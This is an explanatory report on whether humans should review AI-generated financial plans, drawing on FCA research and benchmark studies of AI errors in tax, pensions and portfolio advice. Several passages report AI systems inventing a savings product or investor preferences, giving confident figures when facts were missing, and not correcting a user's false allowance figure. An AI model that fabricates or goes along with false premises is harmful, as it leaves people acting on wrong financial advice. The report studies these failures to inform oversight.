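# Human review of AI-generated financial plans before they are carried out

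## How an AI-generated financial plan becomes a transaction

An AI-generated financial plan is a set of recommendations about a person's money that an AI system writes using information the person gives it or lets it access. Suppose a woman of 58 asks a chatbot whether she can stop work at 63. She types in her salary, the £190,000 she has in two workplace pensions, and the £38,000 left on her mortgage. A minute later, it gives her a plan to pay another 3% of her salary into her current pension, transfer the old pension into it, hold 60% of the total in a global share fund, and take part of the pot as tax-free cash at 63 to clear the mortgage.

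Nothing has happened to her money yet, and she can close the window without losing any. Her finances change only when an instruction reaches a pension provider. The debate about human review is over whether someone other than the client should look at the plan before that instruction goes out, which decisions this should apply to, and who the reviewer should be.

### The stages from question to transaction

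| Stage | In the retirement case | Who or what may act |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied | She types in her salary, pensions and mortgage | The client, or software with access to her accounts |
| Options suggested | Stop at 63, stop at 65, or go part-time from 62 | An AI system, a human adviser, or the client herself |
| One option recommended | Stop at 63, with the transfer and the share fund | An AI system or a human adviser, though the law limits who may do this as a business |
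| Decision taken | She resolves to go ahead | The client, or a person or system to which she has given authority |
| Transaction executed | The transfer request and the new fund choice go to the provider | The client, an adviser or an AI agent sends the instruction, and the provider carries it out |
| Result monitored | Someone checks whether the pot is on course for 63 | The client, an adviser, the provider or software |

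Execution is the step that binds her, such as placing an order, filing an election, signing a contract or moving money. Her plan contains several of these steps, spread over years. The higher contribution could start next month and the transfer might take some weeks, but the tax-free cash is five years away, and by then the tax rules and her health may both have changed. Approving the whole plan on the day she reads it is therefore weak consent to its last transaction, and a reviewer who sees the plan only once provides a similarly weak check on that transaction.

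Most people who use AI for their finances still get no further than a recommendation before carrying on by hand. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, commissioned a survey of 5,026 people with a day-to-day bank account in April 2026. According to Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 72% of those who used AI for a personal finance task had it summarise or explain information, and 61% had it suggest what they should do. Only 24% uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements, and 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

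### Information, guidance and personal advice

General information is the same for everyone, such as an explanation of how tax-free cash works or what a share fund is. Guidance helps a person narrow her choices without telling her which to take, for instance by listing three common ways people five years from retirement reduce their exposure to shares. Personal advice recommends a particular course to a particular person based on her circumstances. "Transfer the old pension and put 60% in this fund" is personal advice in the ordinary sense, whether a person or an AI produces it. The legal tests for personal advice are narrower and differ between countries.

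Human professionals usually keep these three separate, because staff on a helpline that gives only guidance will decline to go further. A chatbot conversation can cover all three in four messages, with nothing on the screen to mark the change. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes a longer version of this progression, in which a consumer starts by asking an application about a product and the application later compares options, recommends one and completes the steps. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, led the review for the regulator's board, which wanted to know how AI could change retail finance by 2030.

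WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes how David Kendrick, a 53-year-old IT manager in Ohio, asked ChatGPT whether to put a pay rise towards his debts or into his Roth IRA, a US retirement account funded with taxed income. ChatGPT suggested the Roth IRA, and he followed that advice. He gives ChatGPT copies of his records but no direct access to his accounts, and he sees a human adviser once a year.

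ChatGPT, like Claude and Gemini, is a general-purpose AI system that nobody built or authorised as a financial adviser. A robo-adviser is a regulated service that assigns and manages portfolios by fixed rules, usually without a person checking each client's case, so automated investing without such checks is already common. A firm can test fixed rules in advance and expect the same client answers to produce the same portfolio, whereas, as Mills notes, current AI models may give different answers to similar questions when the wording or context varies. The chatbot also covers far more topics. A robo-adviser would have placed the woman's pension money in a portfolio but could not have advised her on her mortgage.

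Suitability is the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's aims, knowledge, willingness to take risk and ability to bear loss. The woman's plan could have no arithmetic mistakes and still be unsuitable if a fall in share prices when she is 62 would leave her unable to stop working.

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. The woman with her chatbot literally meets this definition, since nothing moves until she acts, so the phrase is a poor guide to how much protection anyone has. That protection depends largely on who the person in the loop is, what they know and at which stage they come in. In *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, Kirk, Toms and colleagues, lawyers who advise financial firms, tell firms to write down what the person in the loop should do and when that person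 can intervene.

### The five human roles in the Mills Review

Mills sorts uses of AI into five roles, based on what the human still has to do. The scheme draws on a July 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues on levels of autonomy for AI agents. The retirement plan can fall under any of the five roles.

As an operator, the woman uses AI for a defined task, such as explaining the charges on her old pension or summarising the transfer terms, and does the planning herself.

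When the system acts as a collaborator, it and the user plan together. The system projects her retirement savings at 63 and at 65. She replies that she would rather keep the mortgage than work two more years. The system then redrafts the plan, and she corrects it again.

The consultant role is harder to define because Mills describes it in two ways. In his executive summary, the AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the human decides. In his fuller description, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. His example is a system that builds a plan for switching products and asks for the customer's preferences. Under the first description, the woman reads a finished plan and accepts or refuses it. Under the second, she answers questions about what she wants, but it is unclear who makes the decision. The chatbot plan in the opening case falls somewhere within this role, and the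 first description is safer for human review because it leaves the decision to a person.

The system prepares the transfer request and the fund switch, and the approver authorises the steps that the designers have classed as key. If the designers treat the transfer as key but the choice of fund as a detail, the approver may authorise a harmless-looking transfer without ever checking which fund was chosen.

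As an observer, she sets limits in advance, such as no more than 60% in shares and no transfer that carries an exit charge. The system moves money within those limits and keeps a log for her to read. She consents to a class of transactions before the system recommends any of them, and learns about each one afterwards.

Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous. A household can also take different roles for different transactions. The woman could sensibly be an observer for her monthly contributions and an approver for the pension transfer. Mills finds that accountability becomes harder to trace as a person's role gets closer to that of an observer.

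The scale measures how much the human does but not how well equipped they are to do it, which also matters for reviewing financial plans. The approver might be a chartered financial planner with the client's full file open, or the client tapping "confirm" on a train.

### Three kinds of review

Client review is the cheapest kind and by far the most common. The client knows her own facts and wishes better than anyone, so she will notice if the plan has the wrong mortgage balance or assumes that she wants to move house. She is much less likely to notice an outdated tax rule. Yonder/FCA asked people who had used AI while choosing a financial product what they did next. Depending on the product, between 62% and 80% compared the AI's advice with information from a provider or another source, between 14% and 25% followed the suggestion, and between 13% and 21% spoke to a real person at a provider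 or another financial organisation. People could give more than one answer, so some who followed the suggestion may have checked it first. The figures are encouraging but limited, because "compared" could mean anything from glancing at a bank's website to redoing the calculations, and the "real person" may have been a call-centre clerk with no licence to advise.

A qualified reviewer, who has the training to judge the advice and a licence where the law requires one, sees the plan before it is carried out and can stop it. The reviewer's main advantage over the client may be asking questions the client would not think to ask, such as whether she would lose a guarantee by transferring the old pension. Someone has to pay for the review, which also delays the plan.

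A firm can also let transactions go through and have staff examine a sample of cases afterwards, perhaps one in fifty. Sampling is good at finding a fault that affects many cases, and the firm can then correct the system and compensate clients. It does little for the individual whose transaction has already gone wrong, and it doesn't meet the definition of a human in the loop because nobody approves transactions before they take effect. Mills lists a related arrangement, review by exception, in which staff see the cases that the system or a rule has flagged, alongside approval before action and supervision while a process runs. A random sample can also turn up errors that nothing flagged. Neither method helps the woman with the chatbot, because no advice firm holds a file on her.

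### How many people use AI in this way

Estimates of the share of people who use AI for their finances range from about one in six to more than half. Much of that variation is probably due to differences in what the surveys asked.

In the United States, the research company JD Power asked 4,000 people about their financial health, and 40% had used AI in the previous three months to help manage their finances, WNYC reported in August 2026. The share is higher when the question is broader. *Who Still Needs a Banker's Advice?*, in Banker & Tradesman, cites both that 40% and another JD Power finding, that 53% of customers had turned to AI tools for financial advice in the past three months. In the July 2025 survey behind JD Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices*, 51% said they had used an AI tool "to get financial advice or information", which would include asking a chatbot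 what a credit score is.

Other surveys find much lower use. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Consumers Ask AI Twice* found that 22.5% of US consumers in September 2026 had used generative AI for money management at least once in the previous twelve months, a share that had changed little in a year. JD Power's figure was 40% over just three months, so the two cannot be measuring the same behaviour. In the UK, Yonder/FCA found that 16% of people currently used an AI tool to help with, or do, at least one task such as budgeting, reviewing a pension or completing a tax return. A substantial minority seems to use AI for something they would call managing money. Surveys find majorities only when they also count looking up information.

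In Canadian figures from JD Power, 73% of those who had used AI for financial advice said they acted on it, about the same rate as for advice from their bank. The UK finding was much lower, with at most a quarter following the AI's suggestion. The two results may be compatible, because someone who compares sources and then goes ahead could be counted either as following the AI's suggestion or as not following it.

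To measure willingness to hand over the decision, the UK survey asked about hypothetical products. Each respondent read about three versions of an AI product for one area of finance, such as insurance or saving and investing, and said how likely they would be to use each "if it were available to you now". For an AI that only recommends, 36% said they definitely or probably would. The share was 30% for one that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% for one that acts alone on instructions or goals set in advance. For saving and investing, the area closest to the retirement plan, the shares were 34%, 28% and 20%.

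The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) describes the 20% as 1 in 5 UK adults "already open to AI making decisions for them". That is a fair summary, provided it is read with two facts in mind: the person sets the limits, and 68% said they would probably or definitely not use this kind of AI. All respondents saw the three versions in order of increasing autonomy, which may have exaggerated the decline across them. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt* reports similar figures for the US, where the share of respondents interested in letting AI manage their money directly fell from 20% in the autumn of 2025 to 16% in July to September 2026.

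When HSBC asked affluent US investors about their ideal approach, 38% chose using AI to generate ideas or analyse information and a financial adviser to validate the result. InvestmentNews' *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (2026) reports that half of Generation Z, the youngest adults, chose this combination. Only 7% of all respondents called AI the most influential factor in their latest investment decision. HSBC sells financial advice, and its respondents can afford to buy it. Across the UK population, 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills.

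## Errors from missing facts, wrong rules and faulty calculation

A financial plan can be wrong before anyone asks whether it suits the client. The client may have left out a decisive fact. The AI system may have applied a rule that has changed or that applies in another country, or miscalculated even with the right facts and rules. In the retirement case, the plan would read just as well with any of these mistakes. The woman might not have mentioned that her old pension carries a guaranteed income. The plan might use the US age for penalty-free withdrawals, or count her employer's contributions twice.

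### How one missing fact reverses an answer

In May 2026 the UK government launched GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers only from official guidance pages. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who cannot afford an adviser, tested it that month and described the test in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The testers told the chatbot their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they would have to repay their winter fuel payment, a state contribution to pensioners' heating bills. The chatbot said they would not.

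According to LITRG, the charge that recovers the payment applies when a person's total taxable income, not just their pension, is over £35,000. A pensioner whose only income is a £33,000 pension keeps the payment. If the same pensioner also earns £2,500 a year from a part-time job, the total is £35,500 and the charge applies. Someone who doesn't know that the test covers all taxable income has no reason to mention the job. The chatbot did suggest, further down, checking income against the threshold, and it linked to the right guidance, so a patient reader could have caught the mistake. Asking "Do you have any other taxable income?" first would have prevented it.

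Danielle Harrison, who founded a financial planning firm in Missouri, had the same problem with a larger decision. She told an AI model that her husband was joining the business and asked how they should structure it. WNYC reports that the model firmly recommended an S corporation, a US tax status that can reduce the payroll tax owners pay on their profits. As Harrison added more information, the model changed its recommendation to an LLC, or limited liability company. She said that without her background knowledge she would have ended up with the wrong answer.

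WNYC does not report which detail changed the recommendation. The two answers are not strict alternatives, because an LLC is a legal form under state law and can choose to be taxed federally as an S corporation. A reviewer would first have asked whether Harrison wanted to choose a legal form, a tax status or both. The reviewer would then have asked what form the firm has now, whether her husband will be an owner or an employee, and how much profit would remain after paying both of them a reasonable salary, since the tax saving comes from that remainder. The reviewer would also need to know what the state charges and what running a payroll would cost. GOBankingRates' *4 AI Money Tips Experts Say Could Wreck Your Finances* quotes an expert, Gondaliya, who says AI ignores both costs, along with self-employment income, when it tells freelancers to incorporate.

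### Whether AI systems ask for the facts they need

In ThinkAdvisor's *AI Financial Plans Can Be Polished, Personalized and Wrong, Advisors Say* (2026), advisers said that clients don't always know what information the AI needs. A lot depends on whether the system asks for it. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), from the Universities of Tokyo and Glasgow, tested this with real conversations in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* In late 2024 they recruited, through a university, 64 adults with an interest in investing, and kept 60 after discarding invalid data. Each participant read a short story about a fictional investor and answered the AI adviser's questions as that person.

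One of these three investors wanted growth and liked healthcare companies, one wanted steady income from established firms, and one took risks on undervalued companies. Each story contained three preferences for the AI to discover. Every version of the AI adviser ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It asked questions until it judged that it had enough information, which typically took about five minutes.

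On average, the AI identified 70% of the preferences correctly. A human financial expert doing the same job identified 85%, and guessing would have given 50%. The AI matched the expert on the growth investor, at 78%, and came close on the income investor, with 82% against 89%. It scored 53% on the risk-taker, while the expert scored 89%. Participants caused some of these failures, for example by confusing growth stocks with value stocks. The AI also made up preferences, particularly when participants sounded unsure or contradicted themselves.

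The participants then discussed four stocks with the AI and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. Takayanagi and colleagues compared these rankings with an expert's, using a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, with 0 meaning no relation. The correlation averaged 0.11 when the AI had no information about the investor and 0.31 when it had the profile from the first conversation. It rose to 0.48 when that profile was mostly right. With a mostly wrong profile it was −0.23, so participants tended to prefer the stocks that suited their investor least.

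The averages imply that only about seven people were in that last group. Someone who misread the story would have answered the questions and ranked the stocks badly whatever the AI told them, so the AI may not be the only cause of the negative figure.

Users barely noticed the difference in quality between an AI that had their profile and one that knew nothing about them, which is a serious problem for client review. On a seven-point scale, they rated the two 5.72 and 5.76 for understanding their needs. They clearly favored the AI with the profile only for providing better financial information. In a separate comparison, participants ranked stocks less accurately with a cheerful, extroverted AI than with a cautious, conscientious one (0.12 against 0.26), yet they were more willing to use the extroverted one.

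The study is small, the participants had no money at stake, and far stronger models have since replaced Llama-3.1 8B. No replication with a current model appears to exist. *One Size Fits None* (2026) finds that chatbots' portfolio advice follows the client's stated risk tolerance too closely, and still lists as an open question whether advice improves when the AI gathers facts over several turns.

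Tests in related fields suggest that newer models ask better questions but still miss a lot. *LexPilot* (2026) tests AI systems on consultations with laypeople about Chinese civil law. The prompt includes an instruction to ask a clarifying question, and a model passes if it asks at least one relevant, answerable question in two rounds. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, failed in 25.83% of consultations. Clients don't usually give that instruction, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be higher.

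Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, removed a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income, from 78 US tax cases. They told six models to return no figure if the facts did not determine the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed this instruction most often, in 92% of cases, but Qwen3.7-Plus did so in only 27%. Qwen's most common response was a tax bill of exactly $0, which a taxpayer could easily take to mean that no tax was owed.

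The most realistic of these tests is *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab. It gives an AI agent a blank 2025 US tax return and part of a fictional taxpayer's information. The agent can get the rest only by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what is asked. A certified public accountant reviewed all 55 cases and their correct returns. Of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field correct on the most returns, at 64.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 most often got the final outcome right, at 81.8%. The paper is still under review, and the published results do not separate failures to ask from errors in applying the rules.

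Chatbots ask sensible questions when a fact is obviously missing. In 2026, Which?, the UK consumer organisation, asked five AI tools how much a person could borrow for a mortgage. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews initially asked only for salary. Nearly everyone knows that a mortgage depends on salary, but far fewer people would think to mention a part-time job when asking about a heating payment.

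### Outdated and foreign rules

In the same investigation, Which? put 15 common questions on pensions, tax, debt and other money matters to the free versions of these tools. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT directed someone looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, and invented a savings product. When a question about travel insurance did not mention the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini gave 60 to 180 days as the period of medical history that insurers examine. UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years.

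Researchers marked each answer for accuracy, and average scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Because these are average marks, they don't show what share of the answers were wrong. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said it got different results when it tested ChatGPT with web search on. Both objections have some merit, since Which? tested only free tools and companies update them constantly, but many households use those free tools.

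A client who checks one chatbot against another may not discover an outdated rule. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, for example, both gave out-of-date capital gains tax rates. Disagreement between chatbots does not prove that one of them is wrong, either. In *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, University of Georgia researchers asked seven chatbots how much a family should keep for emergencies. Claude recommended $37,500, about $10,000 more than the others on average, but the researchers did not call either answer wrong.

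Workplace pensions add another difficulty because each scheme has its own rules. According to Corporate Adviser's *AI-powered search tools struggle with pension content but most trust answers*, the consultancy Quietroom found that ChatGPT and Google answered questions about one scheme using the rules of others. An AI agent from OpenAI also gave the wrong retirement date for a member who had left the scheme, and missed text in expandable sections of scheme websites. The woman of 58 could therefore receive a clear answer that is accurate for another scheme but wrong for hers.

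Restricting a chatbot to official sources reduces this risk but does not remove it. GOV.UK Chat should have no reason to quote US law, but it told LITRG's testers that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax. UK tax law generally treats this kind of gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. The chatbot was 90% accurate across all topics in the government's own testing, but LITRG's smaller test suggested a lower rate for tax. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute sent AI models more than 22,000 prompts about UK public services, including how to apply for universal credit, and found the models' answers unreliable.

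### Calculation and contradictory facts

Models have quickly become better at calculation. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave the leading models all the information they needed for 51 fairly simple US tax returns, and the best model got fewer than a third right. DAPLab's top score in 2026 was 64.0%. It used a different set of returns, but its agents also had to find some of the facts themselves.

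Sadowski and Chudziak's unaltered cases isolate the arithmetic better, because each model had both the facts and the relevant law. The four most accurate models came within 10% of the correct tax in 89% to 97% of cases. A 10% error could still be hundreds of dollars, and they came within 1% in only 81% to 90% of cases. Of the other two models, GPT-5.2 came within 10% in only 30% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 18%. They had to return a single number without working through the steps first, so these scores probably understate what they can do in normal use.

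Sadowski and Chudziak also added a contradiction to some of the cases, such as a married couple who filed separately in one sentence and jointly in another. The four accurate models usually ignored the conflict, returning the same answer as before in 63% to 76% of cases. When asked only to check the facts, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. A second automated check could therefore catch many of these errors before a human reviewer saw the plan, and would cost little to run. It would be less useful for missing facts, because the models reported something missing in 80% of the unaltered cases, and a client who gets that warning so often will soon ignore it.

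AI tools can also fail to correct a client's false statement. In a 2025 test, Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, although the most a person could put into these tax-free accounts each year was £20,000. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure, and both gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules.

In longer answers, omissions appear to be a bigger problem than bad arithmetic. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) set 193 research questions, mostly on US corporate tax, and had an AI judge mark the answers against checklists written by tax professionals. The best score for calculations was 88%, the highest in any category, but only 49% of the best model's answers passed every check. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the shortest answers, passed every check on 21% of questions. Vals AI attributes this more to missing elements than to false ones. Household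 tax is simpler, but a true answer can still leave out the condition that matters most to the client.

The rates below come from different tasks, so they show the size of each problem in its own setting and cannot be added together.

| Error | Who measured it, and on what | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a figure although a necessary fact is missing | Sadowski and Chudziak, six models on US tax | 8% to 73% of cases |
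| Failing to ask a useful question when told to ask | *LexPilot*, best model on Chinese civil law | 26% of consultations |
| Ignoring a contradiction and giving the original answer | Sadowski and Chudziak, four most accurate models | 63% to 76% of cases |
| Missing the correct tax by more than 10% with all facts supplied | Sadowski and Chudziak, four most accurate models | 3% to 11% of cases |
| Omitting or misstating at least one required element | Vals AI, best model on mainly corporate tax | 51% of answers |
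| Getting at least one key field of a tax return wrong | DAPLab, best model on US household tax | 36% of returns |

The table has no row for outdated and foreign rules because Which? and LITRG give examples of them, not rates. Reviewers with limited time may benefit most from knowing where errors cluster. In DAPLab's test, Claude Opus 5.5 made mistakes on the deduction for medical and dental costs at 5.2 times its average rate.

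### Surveys of losses from AI advice

According to several surveys, people have already lost money by following AI advice, but the businesses behind these surveys tend to have an interest in the result. Edginton (2026), in *Why relying on unverified chatbot financial advice leads to costly errors*, writes that half of UK accountants and bookkeepers say businesses have lost money this way. He is an executive at Dext, which sells software to accountants, and he doesn't give the sample size or say who ran the survey. Each of those respondents may have heard of only one case, so the figure does not show that half of businesses have lost money.

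Pearl.com, which connects customers with human professionals, surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2025. Daily Maverick reports that 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, while FA Magazine (2025) reports that only 20% of respondents had used AI for personal finance. If both figures describe the full sample, nearly everyone who used AI for their finances lost more than $100, which is hard to believe. The 19% may refer to a smaller group, or respondents may have understood the two questions differently.

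The highest figure comes from NerdWallet, a personal finance website that answers many of the same questions as chatbots. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *I Put a Chatbot's Financial Advice to the Test*, 52% of Americans who had used a chatbot for personal finance questions told NerdWallet the advice had lost them money. That figure could include investors whose shares fell after a reasonable recommendation.

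Self-reports can also miss losses. The finance professor writing in Daily Maverick thinks Pearl.com's figure is probably too low, because people can report only the losses they notice, and a tax mistake may stay hidden until an audit. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than these surveys suggest. A better estimate would need to compare what people did on AI advice with what they would otherwise have done.

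## Whether the recommended portfolio suits the person

A plan can use the right facts, current rules and correct arithmetic and still put too much or too little of a client's money in shares. No formula gives one correct portfolio for each client, and two good advisers might recommend share allocations ten percentage points apart. But they would largely agree on which facts matter, so researchers can test whether AI systems take those facts into account.

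### How a suitability judgement works

Whether a portfolio suits someone depends on their risk tolerance, risk capacity, time horizon and need for cash. Risk tolerance is how much risk the person is willing to take, and risk capacity is how much loss their finances can bear. The time horizon is how long the money can stay invested, which matters because markets can take years to recover from a crash. A need for cash along the way can force the person to sell before markets recover.

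Tolerance and capacity can conflict. Suppose the 58-year-old woman truthfully tells the chatbot that she is comfortable with substantial risk, having sat through the last two crashes without selling. The plan puts 60% of her £190,000, or £114,000, in a global share fund. In the UK she can normally take a quarter of her pension savings tax-free, which is £47,500 today and more than enough to clear her £38,000 mortgage. If shares halve just before she turns 63 and the rest holds its value, her savings fall to £133,000 and the tax-free quarter falls to £33,250, which is too little to clear the mortgage.

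A quarter of her savings will cover the £38,000 only if the total stays at or above £152,000, so she can afford to lose at most £38,000 of her £190,000. If shares might halve in value, she can hold no more than £76,000 of them, or 40% of her savings. This limit on her capacity for risk is lower than the 60% her tolerance allows, and a cautious adviser would use the lower figure.

This is a rough calculation. Five more years of contributions and mortgage payments would raise the limit, while checking that the money lasts for the rest of her life might lower it. She could also increase her capacity by agreeing that, if markets fall, she would work until 65 or keep the mortgage for longer. A reviewer would ask her whether she is willing to do either before settling on a percentage.

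### Following AI advice for a lifetime

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, studied the advice ordinary people would get by asking questions in their own words. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three short messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend in the coming year and one asking how to invest. They kept 952 responses after screening out vague ones and any that an AI seemed to have written. Only 34% of people gave a dollar amount when describing their finances.

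The researchers then used a life-cycle model, which economists use to calculate how much a person should save, spend and invest at each age when pay, employment, markets and lifespan are uncertain. They simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each year of each life, the program picks a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, swaps in the simulated person's figures and sends it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into dollar amounts. The program then draws that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random.

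In one example, a 26-year-old earning $68,810, with $24,380 saved, wants to go out more without sacrificing those savings. GPT-5.2 suggests an emergency fund covering three to six months of essential spending, automatic investing of 15% to 25% of pay, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converts this advice into $44,378 of spending for the year, $12,445 for diversified share funds and $5,400 for safer savings.

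The results were mostly better than what the respondents were already doing. A third of the respondents held no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone owns shares, and virtually everyone has more than $10,000 by age 30. Shares average about 65% of a person's wealth, and the proportion falls after about age 45. Nearly all of this money is in diversified funds, and people who hold individual stocks, or assets such as gold and crypto, keep only 2% to 3% of their wealth in them.

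GPT-5.2 also mentioned the need for accessible savings in 84% of its answers, although only 6% of respondents had brought it up. When a message described financial hardship, the model sensibly recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower.

All of this assumes that people follow the advice exactly, every year, for decades. Following it once raised share ownership by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The simulation also leaves out borrowing and housing, although "debt" was among the most common words in the messages. Someone with a high-interest credit card balance would usually do better to pay it off before buying a share fund, and the simulation cannot measure that benefit.

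### Round numbers, job loss and rebalancing

The same simulation showed several weaknesses in GPT-5.2's advice, which relied heavily on rules of thumb. 31% of the saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the saving amounts were multiples of $5,000. In retirement, more than 98% of withdrawals were at or below 4% of the person's assets, in line with a popular rule for making savings last. Almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdraws so little. People who follow this advice are unlikely to run out of money, but many would die with savings they could have spent.

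Choukhmane and colleagues expressed this caution as a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's spending relative to this year's. Someone with a factor of 0.96 values next year's spending slightly less than this year's. The factor that best matched GPT-5.2's advice was 1.034, so a person would have to value future spending more than present spending to want to save this much. One defence of the advice is that people tend to save less than an adviser tells them to, so a high target might lead them to save about the right amount.

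The advice after a job loss is harder to defend. When income fell by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, even though the simulated people had substantial savings and it had advised them to build an emergency fund. In the life-cycle model, people in the same position draw on their savings and barely cut their spending.

GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance. If a client wants 60% in shares, and shares rise by 40% while her other investments stay flat, she ends up with 68%. Rebalancing means selling some shares to get back to 60%. GPT-5.2 tended to say where new savings should go and leave existing holdings alone, so portfolios drifted almost one-for-one with the market. A few years of rising share prices could leave the 58-year-old woman with the most risk just before she needs the cash.

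The researchers fixed some of these problems with a structured prompt that gave all of the person's figures, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and instructed GPT-5.2 to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. Spending then fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, and the discount factor dropped to 0.99, but rebalancing did not improve. When the researchers added only the full figures to people's own messages, the spending cuts after job loss stayed nearly the same. Giving a chatbot access to every account may therefore help a client less than writing a better prompt.

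The researchers repeated the main simulation with Gemini 3 Flash, from Google, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. Both recommended more share ownership and larger savings buffers than people had, and both showed the same reliance on round numbers, sharp cuts after job loss and lack of rebalancing. Their discount factors were 1.054 and 1.032.

### The gap between advice to women and men

When the simulation used only messages from women, wealth at 60 was about $60,000, or 4.1%, lower than when it used only messages from men. Most of the gap came from a lower allocation to shares, since total saving was nearly identical.

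To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. Whatever the label, messages by women led to a recommended share of diversified stock funds 0.96 percentage points lower than messages by men. Whoever had written the message, the "woman" label led to a share another 0.54 points lower than the "man" label. The total gap was 1.50 points, so about two-thirds came from what people wrote and one-third from how the model responded to a stated gender. These figures are for a single period's advice from GPT-5.2, and the lifetime gap might not split in the same proportions.

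The two parts mean different things for suitability. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt and safe savings products. If those messages reflect what people want and can afford, different advice may be correct, though some women might have wanted more stocks if anyone had asked. The 0.54 points are harder to justify because nothing about the client's finances has changed. The model may be using gender as a rough guide to risk preferences, which an adviser could ask about.

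The 0.54-point difference between women and men is $540 on a $100,000 portfolio. The recommended share allocation varied much more when GPT-5.2 received the same message five times, with a typical standard deviation of 6.5 points. Unlike a consistent difference between women and men, this random variation cancels out across many clients. Race labels had no detectable effect.

### How much depends on stated risk tolerance

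In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles and judged the advice generally suitable. They found that larger models' portfolios reflected investors' characteristics more than smaller models' did, and they found no gender discrimination. They also found that the portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones, but good past returns do not show that a portfolio suits a particular person.

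*One Size Fits None*, by Jillian Ross and Andrew Lo of MIT, reaches a less favourable conclusion. Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 and savings from nothing to over $8 million. Each profile also listed the client's debts, dependents, investment experience, time horizon and risk tolerance, which had four levels. Four OpenAI models built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo then trained a simpler statistical model to predict the portfolios from the profiles, and measured how much of its predictive power came from each fact about the client.

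The figures below show how much came from the client's stated risk tolerance.

| Model | Allocation to shares | Allocation to bonds | Allocation to cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | Below 30%, behind liquid savings |

The claim that models reduce suitability to one dominant input therefore fits GPT-4o much better than GPT-5.4. Risk tolerance should strongly affect how much someone holds in shares, so 55% is not clearly wrong. With GPT-4o, age, income, savings, debts and time horizon together account for only 12%, so the client's capacity for risk has very little influence. The invented clients may also exaggerate the problem, because the researchers varied each fact independently. A profile could combine a tiny income with millions in savings, whereas these facts tend to move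 together in real households.

Ross and Lo also tested web search, which the model almost never used unless they required it. Searching made GPT-4o's cash allocations depend much less on risk tolerance, whose share of the predictive power fell from 82% to 42%. In the three GPT-5.4 models, searching made different clients' portfolios more alike, possibly because every search turned up the same popular products.

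Newer models look better in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), which tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the same 1,000 invented clients. Each model chose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares for each client. Time horizon affected the choice nearly as much as risk tolerance. On the statistical test used, risk tolerance scored between 1,045 and 1,454, time horizon scored between 963 and 1,036, and every other fact scored below 50. Gender and ethnicity, which the clients' names implied, had no detectable effect. But with only three portfolios to choose from, a difference of half a percentage point in the recommended share of stocks would probably go undetected.

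All three models agreed on the portfolio for 75.3% of clients. When Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 disagreed, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the riskier portfolio 206 times and GPT 5.5 did so nine times. When a client was saving for a house deposit instead of retirement, the odds of a riskier portfolio were about 95% lower with GPT 5.5 and 40% lower with Claude Opus 4.7.

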